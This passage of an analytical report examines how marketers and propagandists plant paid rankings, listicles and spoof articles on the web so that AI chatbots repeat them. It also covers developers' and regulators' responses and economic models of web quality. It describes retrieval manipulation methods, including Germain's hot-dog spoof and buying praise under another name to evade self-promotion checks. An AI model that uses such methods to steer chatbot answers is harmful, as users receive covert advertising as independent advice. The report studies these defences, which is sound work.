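According to Tang and colleagues, the last two audits found that each search engine favours particular platforms, and the one by Li and Guan's group found Baijiahao among the sites cited most in Baidu's AI answers. These findings fit the high share of network articles in Wenxin's answers. They also suggest a simpler explanation than carelessness about manipulation: Baidu may favour its own platform for business reasons, and so include whatever agencies have published there.

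All three audits measure exposure to kinds of sources, and the third also examines what the answers contain. None of them can identify who produced or paid for a page. An answer that accurately repeats a paid ranking would pass a test of faithfulness, so a developer that relied on such tests could improve its score while its chatbot kept repeating advertising. Tang's group therefore wants auditors to trace the producers of cited pages as well.

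In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that referred to Kremlin disinformation. Other observers had taken these references as proof that Russia was deliberately flooding the web to influence AI. The researchers concluded that the references reflected gaps in the available information, not manipulation. On some subjects, a chatbot searching for pages finds little apart from propaganda.

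Many of the commercial results also suggest that chatbots do worse when there are few good sources to find. Podqi found risky links about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones, which have fewer genuine pages. Questions about regional shops went wrong most often, and some of those shops did not exist, so they had no correct page. In Tang's study, even among cited pages with no link to the clients, 49% had listicle titles. A chatbot asked to recommend a face mask may have had few independent tests to choose from.

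Gaps and manipulation are compatible explanations, since the tests with invented subjects suggested that manipulators do best where good pages are scarce. Propagandists can also try to fill a subject with pages of their own. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website posing as an American think tank that published more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm built the site with money from the Israeli government. The amount of text shows what the sponsors hoped to achieve, but not whether any chatbot changed its answers.

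A researcher could separate the two causes by choosing questions for which chatbots cite bad pages, then publishing good pages that answer half of those questions. If chatbots stopped citing the bad pages for that half, a lack of good pages would have been the main cause. If they kept citing them, either their ranking programs would be at fault or the manipulators would be better at getting their pages cited.

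A filter that removes paid rankings lets the chatbot use good pages instead, if any exist. If there are none, the chatbot can either answer from the model's memory or tell the user that it found no reliable source. Telling the user is more honest, though users may like it less.

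## What companies did after manipulation was exposed

Developers rarely explain why they changed how their chatbots choose sources. A defence that appears soon after a news report or a regulator's complaint may be a response to it. The scope of the change can also suggest a motive, since a company worried about embarrassment may fix only the published example, while one that wants better answers has a reason to block the method of manipulation behind it.

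### One false article about hot dogs

The best-documented case is journalist Thomas Germain's spoof article of February 2026. Search consultant Lily Ray had told him that companies were influencing chatbots just by publishing articles on their own websites. He spent about 20 minutes testing this with an article claiming he had eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a nonexistent South Dakota championship. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews repeated the text almost word for word, and ChatGPT accepted it too. Anthropic's Claude did not, though Gizmodo could not tell whether Claude was more discerning or just slower to pick up the page.

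After the BBC published Germain's report, Gizmodo asked Google and ChatGPT about hot dogs again. Google's AI Overview now answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT made up a list of hypothetical champions. When Gizmodo pressed it for real information, it called the claim about Germain misleading or humorous and linked to the spoof.

The answers may have changed without either company doing anything. Before the BBC's report, the spoof was almost the only page on the subject. Afterwards, a chatbot that searched for hot-dog-eating journalists would also find pages explaining the hoax. Google's new answer mentioned a "misinformation case", which suggests it had retrieved one of those pages. Publicity can therefore correct the publicised answer even if the company adds no new defence.

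Germain's second spoof, about invented traffic officers who were famous for hula-hooping, is a better test because it got much less attention. In a Scientific American interview released on 4 March, the presenter searched for these officers, and Google's AI Overview described them as real. Google had already told Germain it knew about the problem and was working on it.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the hot-dog title with a similar article, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Her failure does not show that the chatbot had a new defence, because it was still repeating the original false claim. Germain's explanation is that more pages mentioned his claim, including the BBC article that said it was false.

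Germain had also found commercial examples. Google's answers about hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and companies selling gold for retirement accounts drew on press releases from the firms they recommended. One cannabis brand had got AI to say its gummies had no side effects. Gizmodo retested only the hot-dog example, although the commercial ones matter far more to users.

Google had already responded in a similarly narrow way in January. Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* recounts that Google removed some AI Overviews after the Guardian found dangerous errors in its answers to liver-related searches. The Guardian reported that slightly reworded questions could still produce the summaries. The errors were not known to come from manipulated pages, but the response shows how a company can react to bad press by removing answers to individual questions.

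### Google's rules and its answers

Google changed its spam policy on 15 May 2026, about three months after the hot-dog test. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* compares the two versions. The old policy defined spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems into ranking content highly. The new policy adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

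Ticong reports that Google said the new wording only clarified rules it already enforced. This is plausible, because Google's AI answers rely on the same spam-blocking systems as its ordinary search. The BBC reported on the subject again that month, describing similar tactics used to influence answers about medical supplements and retirement finance. Ray advised the BBC's readers to assume manipulation is happening until companies build better protections.

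The BBC may have hastened the new wording, but the order of events does not prove it. Google seems to have acted against self-promotion before the test. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray examined more than 40 websites whose search traffic began to fall sharply around 20 January. Many had published hundreds of listicles that ranked their own company first. Most had also used other tactics that Google might treat as spam, so the listicles may not be the only cause.

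At about the same time, ChatGPT began citing fewer listicles. The marketing agency Seer Interactive analysed over two million citations and found that ChatGPT cited listicles 30% less in January than in December. Both companies' changes came before the BBC's report, although marketers had been publishing their own experiments for months.

Ray then measured whether the listicles still worked in AI Overviews. She took 100 questions about the best business software and collected Google's answers on three dates between April and June. Google cited a company's self-promoting listicle 323 times, but did not recommend the company in 224 of those cases (69%). *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this share had reached 83% by October.

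The first figure is weak evidence of a new defence, because Ray had no comparable answers from before January and Google might always have left out little-known companies that nobody else recommended. The later rise and the 38% fall in citations are stronger evidence. Rijo notes that Ray has a commercial stake, since consultancies like hers sell help to websites that Google has penalised.

If Ray is right, Google's fix goes well beyond one embarrassing answer. With the fix in place, Google's answers often recommended the rivals that a self-promoting company had listed below itself, so the company's article may have helped its competitors. Well-known brands could still rank themselves first and get a recommendation. New companies would struggle whether or not they were honest, because few other websites mention them.

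Checking whether a company praises itself also doesn't catch praise it has bought elsewhere. PPC Land (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into an agency that places praise for one client on websites owned by its other clients. A liver-tablet maker could avoid this defence by paying for a ranking published under another name.

Some publishers responded to the pressure. Ray found that Shopify, which sells software for online shops, had published more than 100 articles ranking itself first and appeared to be deleting many of them. A company that depends on Google for visitors has more to lose than an agency with hundreds of disposable accounts.

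Google released four spam updates in 2026. But in late October, eight months after the BBC test, Google's John Mueller said that its systems would catch up with tactics such as listicles "eventually" (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*).

### What other developers did

In January, before the BBC test, OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it takes steps to detect, disrupt and expose sources with low credibility or suspected links to covert influence. That description fits political propaganda better than a ranking of liver tablets that is accurate but secretly paid for.

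In August, ChatGPT began restricting many of its searches to particular websites. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, cites tracking by Promptwatch, a GEO company. The share of restricted searches jumped from 0.3–0.5%, where it had been for weeks, to 16–17% on 8 August. Two days earlier, OpenAI had promised paying users more reliable facts and more focused answers, in an announcement that didn't mention spam.

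Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries* interprets the change as a defence. Judging an unfamiliar page is difficult and expensive, and ChatGPT can avoid doing so by searching only websites that are already trusted. In a batch of about 20 legal questions, every citation went to a government website. Listicles and comparison pages, two of the formats that marketers had spammed most, made up a smaller share of the pages ChatGPT retrieved than before.

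The same article acknowledges that saving time and money would produce the same pattern. It also reports that ChatGPT sometimes guessed a company's web address wrongly and searched an unused site that anyone could buy, which makes careful vetting less likely. OpenAI may have wanted both better sources and lower costs. If so, defence against manipulated sources was a by-product, which fits the LessWrong commenter's argument about usefulness.

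The change would help users less with some questions about liver tablets. ChatGPT tends to look for product facts on the brand's own website and for opinions on review sites or Reddit. A user who asks what the tablets contain might get the maker's claims instead of an agency's, though the commercial interest would be easier to see.

On 18 August, Promptwatch reported that ChatGPT had become much less likely to use Reddit in these searches. This fits the fall in Reddit citations reported on The GEO Show, and came about two months after the press reported that peptide sellers were posting on Reddit to reach chatbots. OpenAI gave no reason, and Willison looked for a relevant change in ChatGPT's standing instructions but found none.

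ChatGPT also benefits from Google's defences, which gives OpenAI less reason to build its own. PPC Land reports that OpenAI buys copies of Google's search results, according to court filings. GSQi's *When “Mt. AI” crumbles, ChatGPT can follow*, a consultant's case study, suggests that a website penalised by Google can then lose visibility in ChatGPT too, although ChatGPT kept citing some of the penalised pages.

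Microsoft gave a more openly commercial reason for acting. In January 2026 it advertised for a very senior manager to reduce spam in Copilot and Bing, and Fabrice Canel, a Bing manager, wrote that "spam is killing trust in AI & search" (Search Engine Roundtable, *Microsoft Hiring Very Senior PM To Fight Spam On Bing & Copilot*, 2026). By late February, Microsoft's guidelines for website owners explicitly covered Copilot. According to Search Engine Journal, the rewritten rules also cover text engineered to attract AI citations and have a full section on hidden instructions. The advertisement and rules show that Microsoft cares about the problem, but they don't measure how much manipulated material Copilot still repeats.

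Anthropic's clearest public step targets people who use Claude to create manipulated sources. *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company's updated usage policy now explicitly prohibits seeding search engines and AI answers with misleading content. This could make every company's chatbots slightly harder to manipulate. But the rule applies only to Anthropic's customers, so a marketer who writes misleading articles with another company's model does not break it. Claude also sometimes warns users about spam, and Ray found that it often did so when she asked for the best search-optimization experts.

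Perplexity has said little about manipulated sources beyond its brief replies when outsiders tested its chatbot.

### A broadcast and a regulator in China

In China, state television was the main outlet to expose the manipulation, and the response came from the government. China Central Television aired its report on the fictitious product in March 2026, during its annual consumer-rights programme. The internet regulator's campaign followed, and by early September a regulator had issued a bulletin specifically on malicious GEO.

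China's Advertising Law requires advertisements to be identifiable and applies to the advertiser, the agency it hires and whoever publishes the advertisement. The country's 2023 interim measures on generative AI make a chatbot's provider responsible as a producer of online content and require it to take effective steps to make its output more accurate and reliable. A Chinese developer therefore has a legal reason to defend against manipulated sources even if no user complains.

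The marketers clearly noticed the broadcast, since the network that Tang and colleagues traced changed its headlines but kept publishing. The effect on chatbots is less clear. In October, seven months after the broadcast, known accounts in that network still supplied 18% of the pages that Baidu's Wenxin cited in answer to targeted questions. Nobody had measured this share before the broadcast, so 18% could be a large drop.

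If a regulator mainly pursues marketing agencies, a developer such as Baidu may have little to fear. To learn whether the campaign changed developers' incentives, researchers would need to know whether officials inspected any chatbots or penalised their developers, not just how many marketers they warned.

### Laws against misleading promotion

American advertising rules apply more easily to people who promote products than to chatbot developers. Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has forbidden a business from presenting a website it controls as a source of independent reviews of products that include its own. A tablet maker that runs a fake review site would break this rule, but a company that ranks itself first on its own blog, under its own name, might not. In either case, a developer whose chatbot repeats the ranking has not misrepresented who owns the site.

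Such rules could still reduce manipulation and the work developers must do to defend against it. But enforcing them requires identifying the client, which took Tang and colleagues a large investigation. A paid article may also come from an agency in another country.

Defamation law applies to developers more directly, but it protects the subject of a false statement, not the user who believes it. If a planted page led a chatbot to say that a rival's tablets had poisoned people, the rival could sue, but praise for useless tablets would defame nobody. Most paid rankings praise their client, so defamation suits would give developers little reason to filter them.

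Courts also disagree about how much a warning protects a developer from liability. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely linked an American radio host to embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. ChatGPT had invented the accusation, so the case did not involve a manipulated source. But if a general warning is enough, a developer can protect itself from lawsuits at little expense, without improving its sources. The Munich court that refused to let Google blame the machine took a stricter view.

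Legal complaints already affect which sources Google uses. When a site receives many valid copyright complaints, Google can demote the rest of its content. It uses similar signals for complaints about defamation and counterfeit goods, and for court-ordered removals. This protects users from some dishonest sellers, but only when someone with legal rights has an interest in complaining, and buyers of ineffective tablets rarely know they have anything to complain about.

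### When regulators object to the filter

A developer can also get into legal trouble for filtering too much. News publishers in Europe complained about Google's rule against third-party material placed on a website mainly to exploit that site's search ranking. According to medianet's *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026), they argued that the rule systematically pushed them down in search results and cost them advertising income. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, a law that limits how the largest platforms can use their power.

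Google defended the rule at first, then made concessions to try to settle the case. From 30 August 2026, it stopped applying manual demotions under this rule to results shown in the European Union, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, according to *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also lifted the earlier penalties there. The rule did not change elsewhere, so Google can still demote the same pages in results shown in other countries.

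Google's guidance includes an example that resembles a paid placement. A well-known business publication hosts an unsigned article that links to a marketplace for CBD oils, copies the marketplace's own text and does not disclose its commercial purpose. Google says it would probably act against this page in results outside the European Economic Area. Inside the area, it may only treat that part of the site as separate and rank it on its own merits, and the pages would not immediately lose the benefit of the main site's reputation.

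This matters for chatbots because, in tests by Guerra and colleagues, Gemini used pages on established websites far more often than pages on new ones. If a paid article keeps more of its host's good ranking in Europe, it may also be more likely to appear in Google's AI answers there. Nobody appears to have compared the answers from before and after 30 August, which would help show what the penalty achieved.

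The publishers' complaint is still worth taking seriously, because commercial sections help pay for journalism and Google sells advertisements that compete with them. Berman and Katona's model implies that a search engine may fight unpaid promotion to protect its income, so an outside check on its penalties is reasonable. The settlement terms give websites faster answers to appeals and access to mediation, which could reduce mistaken penalties without helping spammers much.

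The two kinds of mistake carry very unequal possible penalties. Fines under the Digital Markets Act can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Google's search business took in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine would be more than $25 billion. The drop in search quality that Google tested in 2020 would have cost it roughly $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion a year. Actual fines tend to be much smaller than the maximum. In 2025, for example, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million under the same law. But managers can ignore a gradual loss of users more easily than a specific investigation.

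Most chatbot developers do not face this risk, because the Digital Markets Act applies only to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. The developer that has fought spam the longest therefore has the least freedom to penalise it in Europe.

### Failures that nobody reports

Journalists write about tricks that work, so exposed cases make chatbots look easier to fool than they usually are. Claude's resistance, for example, got only a passing mention in coverage of the hot-dog article, which fooled some other chatbots. But exposed cases also leave out successful manipulation that nobody has discovered, which no company has had to respond to.

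The hot-dog hoax was also unusually easy to correct. It was harmless, plainly false and funny enough to attract coverage, which gave chatbots better pages to retrieve. A ranking of liver tablets has none of these traits, and nobody is likely to publish an article explaining that one agency wrote it. A chatbot that no longer repeats the hot-dog claim could therefore repeat the ranking indefinitely.

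A researcher could build on Germain's two spoofs to run a fairer test, by planting 20 harmless false claims, revealing ten of them to the press and the developers, and asking chatbots about all 20 several months later. If only the ten publicised claims had disappeared from the answers, either the developers had fixed those particular examples or the answers had changed because of the news coverage. If the other ten had disappeared too, a general defence would be more likely, although the researcher would have to check that the pages were still in the search index.

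Successful defences can be just as hard to see. Google did not announce that it was demoting self-promoting websites in January, and OpenAI did not say why ChatGPT's searches changed in August. Outsiders noticed both changes because marketers pay for tools that track visits and citations. These tools mostly cover the products that marketers care about, so a filter for false medical claims could go unnoticed. Developers also have a good reason to keep quiet, since explaining a filter in detail helps people evade it.

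A developer's internal records would show much more clearly whether it acted because of a news story, a fall in usage or a lawyer's advice. Companies rarely publish such records voluntarily. The public knows about Google's 2020 experiment with worse search results only because the US government sued the company.

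## Effects on the quality of the web that models draw on

How chatbots use web pages today affects which pages people will write for them to retrieve later. Two processes could make those pages worse, and each needs a different remedy.

Weak defences against manipulated sources can lead to more manipulated pages on the web. If chatbots repeat paid rankings of liver tablets, for example, sellers have a reason to buy such rankings, and agencies write more of them. A good filter would stop this by keeping the rankings out of chatbots' answers.

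Chatbots could reduce the supply of honest pages available to them even if every chatbot filtered its sources perfectly. When a chatbot answers a question using an honest publisher's page and the user never visits that page, the publisher earns nothing from the answer. The publisher may then write less, or block the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) that supply chatbots.

Lost visits do not hurt an agency in the same way, because its client pays for a place in the chatbot's answer. Suppose the web has 80 honest pages about liver tablets and 20 paid ones. If the number of paid pages doubles, their share rises from 20% to 33%. The share rises just as much if half the honest pages disappear instead, even with no new paid pages. If both happen, it reaches 50%.

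### A shared resource that can run out

*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) models the second process. It treats the web that crawlers can read as a shared resource, like a fishing ground that many boats use and nobody restocks. This resource has a volume (the amount of useful content), an average quality, and a lifetime (how long the content stays useful).

The model's results depend on the extraction rate e, the share of a page's value that the developer keeps without sending a visitor back. This rate is 0 for a traditional search engine and 1 for a chatbot that never sends anyone to its sources.

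Publishers can react to a higher e in three ways. Some block crawlers. A publisher of quality θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, compares two incomes:

open: r(1 − e)θ

blocked: ωθ − κ

In Peyronnet's example, full search traffic pays r = 1 per unit of quality, alternatives such as subscriptions pay ω = 0.6, and blocking has a fixed cost of κ = 0.3. The best publisher, with quality θ = 1, would earn 0.3 by blocking, so it leaves once e passes 0.7. A publisher with θ = 0.5 would earn nothing by blocking, so it never leaves. The best publishers therefore leave first, and average quality falls.

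Publishers that stay open earn less, so they produce less new content. They also move towards content that goes out of date quickly, such as live data, because chatbots are best at replacing visits to durable pages. As long as new content keeps up with what goes out of date, the volume of web content settles at a lower level. Beyond a threshold, about 0.738 in the example, new content can't keep up and the volume falls towards zero.

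### Why developers take too much

A short-sighted developer considers only the value of today's answers. Until the first publishers leave at e = 0.7, taking more does not lower average quality, so the developer always takes at least that much. In Peyronnet's example, it would stop at 0.7, just below the collapse threshold. If the same income paid for about 40% less new content, the threshold would fall to about 0.67, but the developer would still choose 0.7 and so cross the threshold before any publisher had blocked it.

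A single developer that plans for the long run chooses a much lower rate, about 0.54. With several developers, each keeps all the gain from its own extraction but bears only part of the damage, so they all extract more. The table applies Peyronnet's formulas to the same example. Volume is a share of the maximum the web could hold, and lifetime is the number of periods it takes content to lose half its value.

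| Long-run developers | Extraction rate | Volume | Average quality | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (traditional search) | 0 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 0.537 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 0.615 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 0.690 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 0.724 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 5.7 |

Competition between patient developers pushes extraction towards the threshold but never over it. Short-sighted competitors do worse. In this example, if there were seven or more of them, each would set e to 1 whatever the others did, and the web would collapse.

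Users do not warn developers when the rate of direct answers, e, is too high. At any moment they prefer a direct answer, even though the rate that is best for them in the long run is no higher than the one a single patient developer would choose. A developer that adjusted its chatbot to maximise users' satisfaction would therefore keep raising e.

### What the model assumes

Peyronnet chose the example's values to illustrate the mathematics, so they don't indicate how close the real web is to collapse. The result on competition also assumes that each further increase in extraction does at least as much damage as the last, that users are divided equally between developers, and that developers never change their extraction rates.

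The more important assumptions are that search visits pay publishers better than the alternatives and that publishers' income determines how much new content appears. These assumptions fit a product-review site that depends on advertising much better than they fit a hospital or a medicines regulator, neither of which needs advertising income to publish a page about liver tablets. The second process should therefore do the most damage to commercial reviews, which are also what paid rankings imitate.

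The model does not include manipulators or defences against manipulated sources, but it can easily be extended by adding a fixed amount of paid content. If that amount were 0.05 on the table's scale, paid content would make up about 5% of the web under traditional search, 12% with five long-run developers and roughly a quarter with 50. A developer could therefore reduce the share of manipulated pages without filtering, by sending more visitors to honest publishers.

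### Paying for a cleaner web that rivals share

Source defence has a similar problem, because a cleaner web benefits every developer whose chatbot draws on it, including those that don't filter out manipulated sources. Suppose five equally popular chatbots use the same pages. An agency charges a client $250 to write a paid ranking, which earns the client $100 from each chatbot that repeats it. If one or two developers filter the ranking out, the client still earns $400 or $300, so it buys the ranking. If a third developer also filters it out, the client would earn only $200 and stops buying, which gives the other two developers a cleaner web without any filtering of their own.

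Each developer would like its rivals to do the work of defending against manipulated sources, which economists call a free-rider problem. This affects only part of the motive for defence, because a filter also immediately improves the developer's own answers, and rivals don't share that benefit. But if few users notice the improvement, this private motive may be weak too.

A developer with 60% of the users in this example could make the ranking unprofitable on its own, so it has more reason to act than a small rival, which can wait for the larger developer to do so. OpenAI already gets some benefit from another company's defenses when it uses Google's search results.

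The free-rider problem is also smaller when chatbots read different parts of the web. Articles on Baijiahao mostly reach Baidu's own chatbot, Wenxin, so Baidu would keep most of the benefit of removing them. Free-riding therefore poorly explains Wenxin's high share of paid articles. If agencies respond to a filter by concentrating on less protected chatbots, each developer has another reason not to be the least protected.

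### How publishers and readers adapt

Honest publishers, like manipulators, adapt their pages to chatbots. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, model publishers who gain when an answer credits them and lose when they stray from what they originally wanted to say. Under common ways of choosing sources, such as crediting only the page closest to the answer, publishers may keep rewriting their pages indefinitely. Only a narrow family of rules guarantees that the rewriting eventually stops. Those rules are not always the best for users or publishers, so a developer that wanted stable sources might have to accept worse answers.

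Readers matter too. Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, study online content in general. Good content costs more to produce but earns the same per view, and readers can either look for it or take whatever comes. High-quality content always disappears if

m σ(1 − σ)(b_H − b_L) < c_A

where m is the number of items, σ is the share of them a reader has time for, b_H − b_L is the extra benefit of a good item, and c_A is the effort of telling good from bad. With 20 items, time for half of them and an extra benefit of 1, the left side is 5. If the effort is 10, readers stop choosing and producers stop trying.

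Paying producers more per view does not change this condition. A chatbot could lower c_A by doing the reader's checking, but only if it can tell good pages from bad. Judging a recommendation for liver tablets takes a great deal of effort, because buyers may never learn whether the tablets worked.

### How much traffic publishers have lost

The evidence that AI answers reduce visits to websites is strong, although estimates of the reduction vary widely. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, cite a randomised experiment in which the overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without improving user satisfaction. They also found display advertising on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited, so a lost visit often means lost income.

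The effect on Wikipedia was much smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about 500,000 English articles with their German and French versions before and after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. Search visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Peyronnet cites an estimate of 15% from an earlier version of the paper. The 5% probably understates the effect on searches that displayed an overview, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States and many searches showed no overview.

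Recent figures for publishers look worse but are harder to interpret. Google sent 40% fewer search visits to hundreds of publishers in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat reported in Abu-Fadel's *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (2026). The decline was twice as steep as in the previous year. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by up to 89% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). This figure is a worst case, and the company has an interest in regulation.

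Total visits have fallen less than search visits. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows US traffic to top news sites dropping by about 30%, from a peak of 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. The peak was the month of a presidential election, which exaggerates the fall. Chartbeat found that direct visits to publishers grew while search visits declined (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*), but *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* (Clarkson-Bennett, 2026) argues that direct visits had been falling for some time and that AI is not the root cause of publishers' troubles.

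Chatbots replace few of the visits that websites have lost, and they spread those visits unevenly. Shi and colleagues found that sites funded by advertising received a smaller share of the visits from ChatGPT than of those from Google, while reference and technical sites received a larger share. This fits the expectation that commercial reviewers will lose the most.

### Whether publishers write less

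Some publishers have stopped publishing altogether. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery mention The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell by 90% following the launch of AI Overviews. But individual closures may not be typical of publishers in general, and the best broad evidence does not yet support this part of Peyronnet's model.

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found no sign that newspapers were cutting editorial jobs faster than others, and the share of job advertisements for editorial work rose. Publishers did not start producing text faster, but the number of interactive elements on their pages grew by 68% relative to retail websites. Zhao and Berman interpret this as a shift towards material that language models cannot easily copy, which is close to what Peyronnet expects.

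The study's main analysis stops in May 2024, just as AI Overviews arrived, so it excludes the largest losses of traffic. It also covers large news publishers, which may respond differently from small review sites. The claim that chatbots cause honest publishers to write less is plausible but so far unproven.

### Which publishers block crawlers

There is better evidence that reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to turn AI crawlers away. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined the robots.txt files of about 4,000 news and misinformation websites. A website uses this file to ask particular crawlers to stay away, and compliance is voluntary. By May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites with a file had asked at least one AI crawler to stay out completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the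 figures were about 23% and 5%.

The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is less clear among sites that enforce a ban by refusing to serve a page. About a quarter of each group refused Anthropic's ClaudeBot crawler, while 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites refused another crawler named Anthropic-AI. A site that blocks one crawler may allow others, so the 60% figure does not mean that most reputable news is missing from chatbots' answers. The researchers did not look at paid product rankings, though an agency that wants chatbots to find its articles has no reason to block their crawlers.

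The timing fits Peyronnet's model less well. In the model, no publisher blocks AI crawlers until it has lost a lot of search income. But the share of reputable sites blocking them had jumped to 50% by January 2024, when search visits to news sites were still stable, according to Zhao and Berman. Those publishers may have blocked crawlers to protect their copyright or strengthen their position in negotiations.

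Blocking does seem to harm publishers, as assumed in the model. Large publishers lost about 7% of their weekly visits within six weeks of blocking, according to Zhao and Berman, and some later let the crawlers back in. The loss may stop other good publishers from leaving, but it also means blocking gives them little protection.

### What chatbots cite now

Neither process has yet clearly affected the pages that chatbots cite. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked four chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The researchers could read 19,154 of the cited pages, and a detection program classified about 16% of these as written by AI. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low, because the researchers divided by all the pages it cited, including those they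 could not read.

In a test, the program flagged none of 200 human-written texts as AI-written, but it missed about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. The true share of AI-written pages may therefore be higher than 16%. These pages are not necessarily manipulative or even bad, and some were on government websites. The study measured the share only once, so it cannot show whether it is growing.

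Studies disagree about whether AI answers cite more credible websites than ordinary search results do. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and found that the websites AI Overviews cited were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results. *The Rise of AI Search* had found the opposite in data from 2024 and 2025. Google may have improved its selection in the meantime, but the two studies also used different questions and measures of credibility. Both compare AI answers with search results from the same period, so neither can show whether the web as a whole is getting worse. Credibility scores for whole websites would also miss a paid article on a respectable site.

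The clearest sign of the first process is the growth of listicles in the Chinese network that Tang and colleagues traced. To test for both processes, researchers could ask chatbots the same product questions every year and record how many honest and paid pages existed for each question and which pages the chatbots cited. An increase in paid pages would point to the first process, and a decline in honest pages would point to the second.

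### Payments, citations and trusted sources

Some publishers gain from chatbots. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe research in which Reddit communities received more comments, from more people, after AI Overviews began to appear. Reddit is among the sites the overviews cite most and has a data-sharing agreement with Google. But the moderators who banned posts about peptides discovered that such gains also attract manipulators.

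Developers are also paying more publishers directly. In a log of 99 licensing agreements, the right to train models is becoming less common (The Media Copilot, 2026, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*). In November 2026, Anthropic paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, for the first time (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*), and the magazine publisher Condé Nast signed a multi-year deal with Meta (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Other publishers are suing, with new cases against Anthropic and Brave (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*).

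In Peyronnet's model, such payments keep good publishers open for longer and help fund new content, especially if the price depends on how much new material a publisher produces. The payments do not stop rival developers from taking too much, so Peyronnet also suggests that developers commit to sending a minimum number of visitors to their sources.

Small publishers may see little of this money. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025, *Large Language Models as Search Engines*) note that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp was worth an estimated $250 million over five years, but they think it unrealistic for every blog or small newspaper to negotiate with every developer. Collective licensing could help, and Yahoo has become the first licensee of a scheme that takes into account how much of a publisher's content an answer uses and whether it credits the publisher (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes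 first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). The New York Times and The Economist are among more than 40 new members of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*).

Paying for use is risky if developers cannot recognise manipulation, because an agency could join a licensing scheme and collect money each time a chatbot used its articles. Charging for each visit by a crawler has the opposite problem, since agencies would let crawlers in for free. A developer trying to save money might then read the free ranking of liver tablets and skip the independent test it had to pay for. Peyronnet argues that a price separates good content from bad only if the developer can estimate what the content is worth and refuses to pay more.

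A list of trusted sources would avoid some of these problems, and a developer that relied on one would have a clear reason to help keep those sources in business. In the answers that Allaham and Diakopoulos collected, the 25 most cited websites supplied only 2.9% of the AI-written pages, so a chatbot restricted to those sites would have avoided almost all such pages. But it would also have lost 76% of its citations, including those to small honest publishers that already struggle to attract visitors.
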